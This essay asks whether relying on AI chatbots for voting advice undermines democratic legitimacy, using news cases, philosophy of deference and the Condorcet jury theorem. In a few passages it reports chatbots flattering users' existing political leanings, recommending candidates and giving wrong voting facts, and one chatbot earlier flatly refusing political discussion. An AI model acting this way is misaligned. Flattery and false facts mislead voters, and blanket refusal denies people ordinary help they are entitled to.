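# Does reliance on AI for voting decisions threaten democratic legitimacy?

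## The question and the argument behind it

Some voters now ask AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for advice on how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, used ChatGPT for that year's US midterm elections. In a conversation that took hours, he had it list every race on his ballot, then worked through the list looking for the candidates closest to his values.

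Johnson mentioned that ChatGPT had flatly refused when he brought up politics before, and wondered whether to go into his guiding principles at all. ChatGPT replied that it could discuss them, investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose", compare evidence and help him reason through his priorities. It added that it should not try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote.

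Johnson usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, in which case he votes for a Democrat or a third party. For the Senate race, he added that he was on the left on immigration. ChatGPT listed what the sitting Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported, including stronger border enforcement and funding for the immigration agencies. It found less on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided crediting her with generic Democratic positions for which it had no evidence. That was careful, but it left Johnson with much more information about Capito than about Anderson, and other West Virginians who asked about the same race may well have received the same uneven comparison.

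Johnson did not think the assistant was neutral and called it "just kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select whatever reinforces a user's existing leanings, leaving people more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world." Assistants also do not always keep to the limit that ChatGPT set with Johnson. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

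### Four kinds of reliance

People who say they "used AI to vote" may differ widely in how much of the decision they handed over.

The least demanding use of AI is looking up facts. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) lists typical questions, such as how to register, when the primary is, where the polling place is and who is running for governor. Americans used to take these to a librarian, an election office or a search engine. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting, for example by sending them on the wrong day, but it doesn't change their opinion of the candidates. Summaries are a borderline case, because the AI selects what to include. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat who appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), photographed his ballot, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate and checked some of the links. He then chose the candidates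 himself and filled in the ballot on the spot. It took him an hour, compared with about 20 hours the time before.

Other voters give an assistant their own criteria and ask it to compare candidates, as Johnson did. Lisa Veldran, a retired city council staffer in Wisconsin, had Gemini draw up a table of the candidates for governor. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026), she regards chatbots as a research tool and does not think they should determine her vote. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then checked the results with friends who knew local politics better. All these voters supply their own values but rely on the assistant's reading of the candidates' records, which can be systematically wrong.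 Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaigns have noticed this and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use.

Voters can also ask AI for a recommendation. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a picture of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude gave her voter guides and described each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted above all to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, and Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. The main difference between the two requests was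 that Taylor had stated an aim in the second. Once a voter has named a goal, comparing the candidates against it is nearly the same as recommending one.

The last kind is letting the system decide. Jeremiah Hain, a Los Angeles psychotherapist who had neither the time nor the desire to do his usual research, had ChatGPT help him choose candidates for mayor and other offices. He said he respected its intelligence, "I guess". It is hard to tell from outside how close he came to handing over the choice. Some researchers have handed it over completely, at least in experiments. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) review projects that train language models to predict a person's political preferences, so that the model can stand in for that person when a group makes a decision. One project used survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election. Lazar and Manuali conclude that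 language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making, but they see a useful role for them in the informal public discussion around it.

Whether a chatbot recommends a vote or decides it depends on how the voter responds. Two people could have identical chats in which they are advised to vote for Bass. One weighs the advice against what she knows of the candidates, as she might weigh a newspaper endorsement, while the other copies it onto the ballot without using his own judgement, which philosophers call deference.

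### Legitimacy, and two accounts of where it comes from

Suppose a town votes by 5,200 to 4,800 to build a flood wall and pay for it with a new local tax. The 4,800 owe the tax like everybody else. Democratic legitimacy is the property that gives such a decision the right to be enforced on the people who opposed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) describes political authority in similar terms, as a right to rule by issuing commands and possibly enforcing them by coercion. "Legitimacy" also has a descriptive sense, which refers to whether people believe that their rulers have this right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates the moral sense from the descriptive one because people can be wrong about who has the right. If the town clerk secretly rigged the count, everyone might believe the town had a right to collect the tax when it did not. Losers who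 wrongly suspect fraud in an honest count still owe the tax. The worry about AI advice concerns the right itself, so a poll on whether voters are comfortable with chatbot-advised elections would not settle it, whatever the result.

Epistemic democrats have an answer to why 400 extra votes should confer a right of this sort. They hold that democracy is justified at least partly because its procedures tend to find good or correct decisions. The town's question, whether the wall will prevent more damage than it costs, has a better and a worse answer. Each resident has some evidence, such as a memory of the last flood or knowledge of the builder's earlier work, and the vote pools it. A coin toss would have treated the two camps just as evenly, but it would have used none of this evidence. Because the view is about tendencies, one useless wall does not refute it, and the tax for that wall can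 still be binding if the procedure that approved it is a good one. Some epistemic democrats treat reliability as one of several supports for democracy, while others think democracy has no adequate claim to legitimacy without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the technical core of epistemic democracy as a family of mathematical results on when a majority does better than its members.

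Proceduralism is the view that a decision is legitimate because of how it was made, whether or not it is correct. On this view, the 4,800 owe the tax because each of them had an equal vote, regardless of whether the wall holds back the river. If the town had instead left the decision to a hydrologist who is right more often than the voters are, it might have got a better wall, but the tax would not have been binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* treats it as an open question whether procedural features are enough or whether the quality of the decisions matters as well. One can hold that both are needed. Lazar and Manuali value democracy both as a means to good results and apart from its results, and they object in particular to automating the parts of the process that are valuable apart from results.

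### The argument in five premises

Furlanis and Cerovac (2025) raise a related worry in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*. They take from John Stuart Mill the idea that the quality of democratic decisions depends on the capacities of participating citizens and on how well the procedures organise those capacities. They argue that overreliance on AI tools, together with misinformation and deepfakes, undermines the capacities and thereby endangers the legitimacy of democratic procedures. Their remedy is closer cooperation between citizens and AI. The argument below instead concerns what happens to a majority when many of its votes have a common source, so it could succeed even if AI left every voter as capable as before.

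1. Majority rule has part of its justification in the fact that many independent judgements, taken together, tend to be right.
2. Voters who take advice from the same few AI systems share their errors.
3. The majority is then about as reliable as the advisers.
4. Enough voters rely on AI for this to matter.
5. A loss of reliability is a loss of legitimacy.

If all five hold, reliance on AI for voting decisions makes the decisions of a democracy less legitimate than they would otherwise be.

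In premise 1, judgements are independent if learning whether one voter is right doesn't change the odds that another is. Some people in the town overestimate the river and others underestimate it, and in a large vote many of these mistakes cancel. Anyone defending the premise would have to show that the questions voters decide in elections have better and worse answers, that voters choose the better answer more often than chance would, and that they judge independently enough for pooling their judgements to work.

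Voters' mistakes stop cancelling out when they share a source. If half the town has read the same faulty summary of the flood records, those voters are wrong in the same direction, and the other half may not be able to make up for it. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on measuring opinion leaders' influence, notes that such correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

 

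*Bridging Dependence* lists both systematic bias and correlated error as threats to that advantage, and a shared adviser could cause both. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence that people who consult AI systems err in the same direction, and do so more than people already did when they read the same newspapers and talked to the same neighbours. Johnson's complaint is relevant here because an assistant that flattered each user's existing leanings would not push them all in the same direction.

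Premise 3 is largely mathematical. Defending it requires showing that, at realistic levels of copying, the majority becomes about as likely to be right as the adviser, and that a majority of the same voters would have been more likely to be right without the adviser. The second condition is easy to overlook, but unless it holds, being "about as reliable as the advisers" is not a loss.

Premise 4 requires showing that the share of voters who follow an assistant's verdict in place of their own judgement is large enough to change how reliable the whole electorate is. Headline figures on chatbot use do not measure that share directly. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5 percent of British voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026. A much larger number use chatbots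 to search for information, but someone who asks Gemini for the address of a polling station has not deferred to it on anything the argument concerns.

Premise 5 moves the argument from statistics to political philosophy. Defending it requires showing that the right to enforce a decision depends on how reliably the procedure finds good ones, and that this right weakens as reliability falls. A proceduralist rejects the first claim, and could accept premises 1 to 4 while holding that the 4,800 owe their tax just as before. An epistemic democrat might reject the second, arguing that a procedure only has to be reliable enough. On that view, a majority could become somewhat worse at finding the right answer without losing any authority.

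## When it is reasonable to rely on someone else's judgement about how to vote

A voter may be sensible to follow an AI assistant's advice even if all five premises are true. Most people know little about most of the races on their ballot, and people in that position usually do well to ask someone who knows more. If so, any damage to majority rule comes from choices that are individually reasonable, and telling voters to think for themselves could leave them worse informed.

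### Why thinking for oneself can be a mistake

The classic defence of relying on others is *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985). Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. For some, even unlimited time might not help. He struggled with freshman calculus, and suspects he could never follow the evidence for relativity.

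Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something because someone else has good reasons for it, even if you don't have those reasons yourself. This is called epistemic dependence. Suppose A has looked into a question and has good evidence for an answer, while B has not. If B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for the answer, then B has a good reason to believe it too. But B's knowledge that A did the work doesn't strengthen the case for the answer itself. B might also rely on C, who relies on A. Such a chain is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence.

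A layperson could try to learn enough to judge an expert's evidence for himself. Hardwig traces this ideal to Kant's maxim "think for oneself" and calls it romantic. Someone who always lived by it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Consulting a second expert about the first doesn't make the layperson independent, because he then depends on the second expert as well. Scientists also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that a layperson who recognises someone as an expert on a question ought not to make up his own mind about it. The layperson can raise objections, but he has to let the expert judge whether they are any good.

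A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Physicists don't need to worry as much about a biased physicist, because they can test her arguments directly. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend belief or, if he can't, admit that he is settling the matter on a nonrational basis.

Hardwig's argument gives only limited support for relying on AI. He restricts it to claims for which there is evidence, so it does not justify a voter taking her values from someone else. The voter also needs good reasons to think that the adviser knows the answer. Jeremiah Hain's hesitant respect for ChatGPT's intelligence is a weak reason to trust it about a mayoral race.

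### Choosing between experts

Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks laypeople can often have better reasons for their trust, and lists five kinds of evidence for when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of each one's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

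A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of expertise. He is much more wary of quick and smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. The warning applies to chatbots, which reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, even when they are wrong.

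Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who couldn't follow the pharmacology could still take a study's sponsor into account.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust, and that laypeople can judge some of them. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone could check the forecast in 2000, but on the day anyone in the city can look up. Forecasters who are repeatedly right in this way earn the trust of people who don't understand their methods. Voting advice can rarely be checked like this, because nobody sees how the losing candidate would have governed. An assistant can still build a track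 record with its statements about polling places and candidates' past votes.

### Why an echo adds nothing

Goldman shows that the seemingly simplest method, counting the experts on each side, can fail completely. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers add no support to the guru's view, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is.

To see why, let H be the claim that a bond measure on the ballot is the better option. X and Y both endorse it. How far their endorsements should move a listener depends on how much likelier they are if H is true than if it is false. This ratio is the product of two factors:

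P(X endorses | H true) / P(X endorses | H false)

multiplied by

P(Y endorses | X endorses, H true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, H false).

Suppose X endorses the measure with probability 0.8 if it is the better option and 0.2 if it is not. The first factor is then 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, and a listener who began at even odds should now be 80 percent confident that the measure is better. If Y blindly endorses whatever X endorses, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the product is still 4 and the listener should stay at 80 percent. The same is true if Y goes along with X only 80 percent of the time, whether or not X is right, because the second factor is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is also 1.

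Y's agreement helps only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the view without X, as a second eyewitness would. If Y is as accurate as X and entirely independent in this sense, the product is 16 and the listener's confidence should rise to about 94 percent. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for flaws in them and agreed only after finding none. If this makes Y agree 90 percent of the time when X is right but 45 percent when X is wrong, the second factor is 2 and the listener's confidence should rise to about 89 percent.

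Voters who start with Claude's recommendation and examine it critically can still contribute evidence of their own, but those who copy it add nothing to what Claude has already supplied, however reliable Claude is. In conversation, someone who knows that five friends all asked the same assistant can treat them as one source, but election officials have to count all five votes in full. Copying can therefore make a large majority less reliable than its size suggests.

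In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal proof of it makes an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds whenever Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. It is less clear how often this is true of real followers, because some choose their guru with care. Suppose a woman tests three assistants on local races that she knows well, and from then on copies the one that did best. Her neighbours learn from her choice that this assistant is probably more reliable than they would otherwise have had reason to think. They would learn nothing from someone who copies whichever assistant came with his phone. But even the woman's choice is evidence mainly about the assistant, and if a thousand people copy it because they trust her test, all their votes rest on one test and one assistant.

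### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A voter who has found a trustworthy adviser still has to decide how to use the advice. According to Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, philosophers disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. Linda Zagzebski is a leading defender of preemptionism, the view that it should replace them. She and Joseph Raz argue from track records that if an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often by following its verdict, and giving weight to your own opinion will only make you less accurate.

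Suppose an adviser is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a voter is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those. A voter who overrules the adviser whenever she feels strongly will lose accuracy unless her strong feelings are a very good guide to the six questions on which she is right and the adviser is wrong.

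But the two views differ little in ordinary cases. If a voter knows only how often she and the adviser are each right, weighing their opinions correctly will also lead her to side with the adviser in all 42 disagreements. The views give different results when she knows something the adviser has left out. For example, she may know that the contractor who would build the new reservoir abandoned its last job in the county, while the adviser hasn't heard. If she replaces her own reasons with the adviser's verdict, as preemptionists recommend, she has to ignore this fact. The rival view, which philosophers call the total evidence view, allows her to take it into account. A preemptionist could reply that people think they have such special knowledge far more often than they do, and that a strict rule protects them from this mistake.

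Lange sides with the total evidence view. He accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to find the truth in some domain, but argues that AI strengthens three familiar objections to replacement.

One objection to replacing your own judgement with an authority's is that authorities miss things that laypeople know. Lange fears that users impressed by an AI system's general record will assume it already accounts for what they know, and so won't mention it. Another objection is that people who hand over their judgement may keep following a bad authority. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but Lange thinks AI systems give no such warning signs and can also shape what else their users see. The last objection is that replacement cuts people off from their own reasons and may not give them any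 others. For example, a doctor may accept an AI diagnosis without understanding which features of the scan led to it.

These objections are harder to make about chatbots than about systems that read scans. ChatGPT's answer to Adam Johnson included a statement that it lacked evidence about one candidate, which is the kind of warning sign that Lange finds missing. Chatbots also readily give reasons, but a voter has no way to find out whether those reasons determined the answer. Lange's worry about knowledge that never comes up seems the most serious of the three for elections, because a voter who photographs a ballot and asks for a list of names has given the assistant almost no information.

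Lange proposes that users defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: the question falls outside the domain where the system has been shown to work, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is more deferential than the name "total evidence" suggests, because when none of these conditions applies, the user follows the system, as a preemptionist would. Unlike a preemptionist, though, she has to watch for the four conditions, and a voter who never checks another source won't find out that a comparably reliable one disagrees.

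Lange also thinks that few current AI systems meet the requirements for being an authority. The best candidates are narrow tools, such as clinically validated medical imaging systems. Nobody has similarly validated a general chatbot's judgement about who should be mayor of Los Angeles, so by Lange's standards a voter would not owe its recommendation deference by default. The voter could still give it some weight, as she might a well-read friend's advice.

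### Is politics different?

Even if a voter who relies on advice is likely to get things right, some philosophers think she also owes something to her fellow citizens. Van Wietmarschen (2019), in *Political testimony*, argues that relying on political testimony conflicts with two democratic values, mutual justifiability and equal opportunity for political influence. In his narrow sense of the term, a citizen relies on political testimony when she takes someone's word directly on the question that a formal democratic procedure asks her to answer. If the ballot asks whether to build a reservoir, "vote yes" is political testimony, but "the aquifer is running low" is not. He holds that relying on experts in general, even for political decisions, does not conflict with the two values in the same way.

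If a proposal to build a reservoir passes by one vote, and the deciding voter can say only that Gemini told her to support it, she has given the losing side no reason that they could examine. And when thousands of people take one adviser's word, that adviser has far more say than an ordinary citizen, which is a worry about political equality even if the advice is good. Van Wietmarschen concludes that citizens have a reason to use their own political judgement when they vote, though other considerations can outweigh it. He adds that democratic societies have a reason to ask citizens only questions that they can answer without taking someone else's word about politics. On this view, a society that puts thirty obscure races on a ballot is partly responsible if voters turn to chatbots.

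Brinkmann (2020), in *In Defence of Non-Ideal Political Deference*, is less troubled. He points out that political problems are hard enough to require a division of labour, and he sees value in solidarity with people who share one's identity or interests. His main argument rests on a distinction between pure and impure deference. Pure deference means accepting someone's view of what is right or valuable because they are supposed to know better. In impure deference, voters keep their own values and rely on the other person for the rest. He argues that most real political deference is impure, and less problematic for that reason.

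Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* illustrates the distinction between pure and impure deference with someone who believes that the minimum wage should be $15 because Senator Bernie Sanders says so. Her deference is pure if she thinks that Sanders understands justice better than she does, and largely impure if she thinks that he shares her values but has spent more time on the economics.

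Woodard uses the distinction to examine a popular defence of following one's party. The defence has two premises:

1. A person's party affiliation reflects her values.
2. If it does, then it can be reasonable, and often is, to defer to others in the same party.

Woodard accepts that deference would often be reasonable if people chose a party because of their values. But she argues that the order is usually the reverse, at least in the United States, where people tend to acquire a party early in life from family and friends and then take on its values. She cites research by Matthew Levendusky, which found that when people's party and policy views no longer matched, they changed the policy view in 53 percent of cases and the party in only 28 percent. A Democrat who relies on other Democrats because they share her values may therefore have got those values from them, in which case her deference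 is pure.

Woodard argues against the second premise that following a party often leads people away from what they want. In experiments she describes by Howard Lavine and colleagues, strongly attached partisans were over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the policy that matched their stated values once they knew which party supported it. She also cites an experiment in which participants classifying made-up shapes preferred to ask people who shared their politics over people who were better at the task, even though they could see everyone's scores. If users treat chatbots the same way, an assistant that flatters their politics will also gain their trust on matters of fact, whether or not it deserves it.

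AI assistants may meet Woodard's main condition better than parties do. For deference to be impure, the voter's values must come before the advice, and Johnson's values came before ChatGPT's advice. The condition would fail if hours of conversation had changed what he cared about without his noticing.

### Party labels and other shortcuts

Voters have always used shortcuts, and the political scientists Samuel Popkin and Arthur Lupia have argued that people can vote sensibly with their help. A voter who knows only that one candidate is a Republican and that the teachers' union supports the other already knows a good deal. Woodard herself quotes Anthony Downs, who wrote in 1957 that citizens cannot master every policy field and will look for help from experts who share their goals. If it was acceptable to get that help from a party or a newspaper, it is hard to see why it would be unacceptable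 to get it from a chatbot such as Claude.

The reply works against anyone who thinks good citizens used to make up their minds alone. It also means that a fair test of AI advice compares it with the shortcuts voters would otherwise use, which are not always good. Woodard reports research by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk on "voting correctly", which means voting as one would if fully informed, given one's own values. Relying heavily on shortcuts made politically unsophisticated voters less likely to vote correctly. More sophisticated voters generally did better with shortcuts, but their chance of voting correctly fell from 77 to 58 percent when the other party's candidate did not fit the stereotype. An assistant that has looked up the candidate's record could help in such a case.

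But voters generally know roughly what a teachers' union wants, so a voter can work out what its endorsement means for her, and someone who dislikes the union can treat the same endorsement as a reason to vote the other way. This is Goldman's evidence from interests. Chatbot advice mostly doesn't provide it, because few voters could say which way a given assistant leans on a school board race. Parties also compete, and when one is wrong, its rival often has a motive to say so. An assistant that serves supporters of both parties can give both the same false information about a candidate, in private conversations that no opponent will see.

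Voters who can't research everything also have an alternative to copying someone else. Woodard suggests that they could form opinions on fewer issues, or hold some opinions more tentatively, and spend their effort on the issues they care about most. On a long ballot, that could mean studying two races and leaving some of the others blank.

### A water bond and an abortion measure

Suppose a county asks its voters whether to borrow $300 million for a plant that would purify wastewater for reuse. The decision depends on how fast the aquifer is falling, whether the plant will work as promised and what it will cost each household. Hydrologists and engineers know much more about this than almost any voter does, and Hardwig's case for relying on them is strong. A voter can also apply Goldman's tests by asking whether an engineer who supports the plant works for the firm that would build it, and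 whether the water agency's past forecasts of demand came true. If she uses an AI assistant, under Lange's conditions she should also check whether it has the county's figures or is relying on general knowledge about water plants.

Ahissar distinguishes two kinds of correct vote in *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*. The correct vote may be the same for everybody, as when jurors decide whether a defendant is guilty, or it may differ from voter to voter because their interests, values or goals differ. If all the county's residents want reliable water at the lowest cost, the vote on the bond is close to the jury case.

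The bond looks less purely technical once someone asks who pays. Every homeowner might owe the new tax, while most of the water would go to housing that hasn't been built yet. A retired couple might then reasonably vote against a plant that a young family should support, even if both accept every figure in the engineers' report. Attitudes to risk matter too, since some people will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of severe rationing and others won't. An engineer who says "vote yes" has therefore answered questions on which engineering gives her no special authority. Van Wietmarschen would object to relying on her advice, because it is political testimony, but not to relying on her report on the aquifer. Brinkmann's distinction suggests that relying on her advice is more acceptable when the voter knows that the engineer shares her priorities. The two positions are compatible, because impure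 deference can be a good way for the voter to reach the right answer and still leave her unable to justify her vote to the people who lose.

The case for deference is much weaker when the main disagreement is moral. Suppose a state votes on a measure that would protect abortion until the fetus can survive outside the womb, and after that if the patient's health is at risk. People disagree mainly about the moral status of the fetus and a woman's claim to control her own body. Covaci (2019) observes that it seems fine to take a professor's word on physics, while taking even a reliable moral expert's word that capital punishment is wrong strikes people as problematic. That intuition could be mistaken, but laypeople also have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert's record. They can check an astronomer's prediction by seeing whether an eclipse occurs, but no future event will test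 a moral claim about abortion in that way.

The measure still raises many factual questions, such as what current law allows, at roughly what week a fetus becomes viable and how courts are likely to interpret "health". A voter who gets these wrong may vote against her own convictions, so she should ask someone who knows. But the answers can involve some value judgements. Whoever writes a summary has to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child", and decide whether to mention rare late abortions or rare medical emergencies.

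Fact and value are hardest to separate when the voter has a definite view that matches neither option. Suppose she thinks abortion should be legal for the first twelve weeks. The current law bans it after six weeks, and the measure would allow it until about twenty-four. She tells an assistant her view and asks which vote comes closer. Like Johnson, she seems to be asking for a comparison, and counted in weeks, the current law is closer. But most abortions take place early in pregnancy, so the measure might match her view in far more actual cases. The choice depends on whether she thinks it worse to forbid an abortion that should be legal or to permit one that should not, and she may never have considered that. If the assistant simply names a vote, it decides that question for her, and she may think it only looked up a fact.

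## The Condorcet jury theorem and what it means for votes to be independent

Good advice can make each voter more likely to be right but the majority less likely to be right, because the majority's reliability also depends on whether voters make the same mistakes. Premise 1, that many independent judgements together tend to be right, usually rests on a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Scholars largely forgot the theorem after his death, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work in the twentieth century.

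### The theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, when one of the options is in fact better. It has two assumptions about the voters. Each of them picks the better option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and their chances of being right are independent. It follows that larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. (To avoid ties, the number of voters is always odd.)

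Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is better than any of its members. For n voters, the same sum is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

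where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 percent.

Adding two voters to a single voter with p = 0.6 shows why extra voters help. The newcomers change the result only if they both disagree with the first voter. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the gain from 0.6 to 0.648. In a larger group, two newcomers can change the result only when the group is split by a single vote, and they are then more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one as long as p is above one half. The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. A coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time may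 well show more tails than heads in eleven tosses, but it will almost never do so in ten thousand.

The same reasoning implies that when each voter is right less than half the time, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. Three voters at p = 0.4 have a correct majority only 35 percent of the time. At p = 0.45, the figure is about 16 percent for 101 voters and less than 0.1 percent for 1,001. Owen, Grofman and Feld's statement of the theorem includes the result that when p is below one half, the probability of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows. According to *Justifying Mass Voting Epistemically* (Sbrozi 2024), the philosopher David Estlund thinks the theorem is "too shaky a basis" for defending democracy because we can't be sure whether p is above or below one half for real voters.

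Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, doubts that people could keep being right less than half the time across a wide range of questions. Anyone who noticed that they were usually wrong could do better by reversing all their judgements. But this assumes that voters find out when they were wrong, and election results seldom show this.

### What independence requires

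The second conclusion is implausible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters with p = 0.51 would have a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. Real electorates are many times larger, so if the theorem applied to them, they would practically never make a mistake in a referendum. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this implausible result comes from the assumption of independence.

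Votes are independent when one voter's mistake is no clue to whether another voter is mistaken too. Independent voters can still agree often. If two of them are each right 90 percent of the time, they will agree on 82 questions out of 100. They can also talk to each other or read the same newspaper. In the town that voted on a flood wall, two neighbours might read the same accurate article, after which one misreads a table and the other forgets a figure. Their mistakes are independent because they have separate origins. If the article itself contained a wrong figure, it would tend to mislead both neighbours, and their mistakes would no longer be independent.

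Votes can fail to be independent even when voters don't communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. The economists all use the same theories to interpret the same data, which make the banks look healthier than they are, so most of them will probably make the same mistake. Bad weather could also correlate their errors if it gave them all headaches.

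Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish several meanings of "independent" by what an observer already knows. The simplest is unconditional independence of opinions, which means that an observer who knows nothing about the flood wall learns nothing about the butcher's opinion by hearing the baker's. Competent voters usually violate this condition, because a competent baker's support for the wall is some evidence that it is worth building, and therefore that a competent butcher supports it too.

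Now suppose the observer already knows that the wall is worth building. She can't learn anything more about that from the baker's opinion, so this source of correlation disappears. Modern versions of Condorcet's theorem usually assume that votes are independent in this sense, given the facts. This independence still fails if both tradesmen have read the same faulty summary of the flood records. If the observer learns that the baker is wrong, she has reason to suspect the summary, and so to expect that the butcher is wrong too.

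The remedy is to hold fixed the summary and everything else that influences more than one voter, such as the campaign, the town meeting and the weather. Each remaining influence, such as a bad night's sleep, affects only one voter. The voters' opinions are then independent given all their common causes, provided that nobody's vote directly affects anyone else's. Dietrich and Spiekermann also hold fixed which option is correct, because a jury theorem is about whether voters are right. They call the correct answer and all the common causes together the "problem" that the voters face.

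The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that discussion doesn't undermine the independence of votes, because a voter who is persuaded by a neighbour's argument is not voting a certain way just because the neighbour does. Dietrich and Spiekermann agree that the votes don't cause each other in this case, but point out that a persuasive speech is still a common cause of many votes. If the speech is misleading, the people who heard it will tend to make the same mistake, however carefully each thought about it. The same is true of advice from an AI assistant, even when voters weigh the advice instead of deferring to it.

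### Why the two premises conflict

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. Dietrich argues that each assumption can be justified, but not both at once, because justifying each one requires a different interpretation of the probabilities involved.

Over all criminal cases, a judge who must convict or acquit is plausibly right more than half the time. Some cases are misleading, as when an innocent man shouts "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, but they are the exception. Over this range of cases, however, the judges' votes are not independent. Dietrich imagines learning that 99 of the first 100 voters on some question got it wrong. We would conclude that the evidence was probably misleading and expect the last voter to be wrong too. If the votes were independent, the 99 errors would not change how likely she was to be wrong.

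We could instead consider one particular case and hold its witnesses, fingerprints and confession fixed. The judges' remaining mistakes are then plausibly independent. But we can no longer assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, because this may be the case with the false confession. To find out whether the evidence is misleading, we would need to know whether the man is guilty, which is what the judges are trying to decide. Elections raise the same difficulty, because even if voters are right about most things, we can't infer that they are right about this flood wall.

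Combining the two plausible halves doesn't produce a theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which each voter is right 99 percent of the time on the easy half of questions and 49 percent of the time on the hard half, or 74 percent overall. The majority in a very large group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right only about 50 percent of the time, less often than a single voter.

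### A theorem that allows for misleading questions

Dietrich and Spiekermann repair the theorem by changing both premises. Votes need to be independent only given the problem, which includes all the common causes of the votes. Voters no longer have to be competent on every problem, but p must be at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. For example, problems on which voters are right 70 percent of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30 percent of the time. The example with 99 and 49 percent fails this test because it has problems at 49 percent and none at 51.

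Under these premises, larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, and nearly always more reliable. But as groups grow, their reliability approaches, instead of 1, the share of questions on which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

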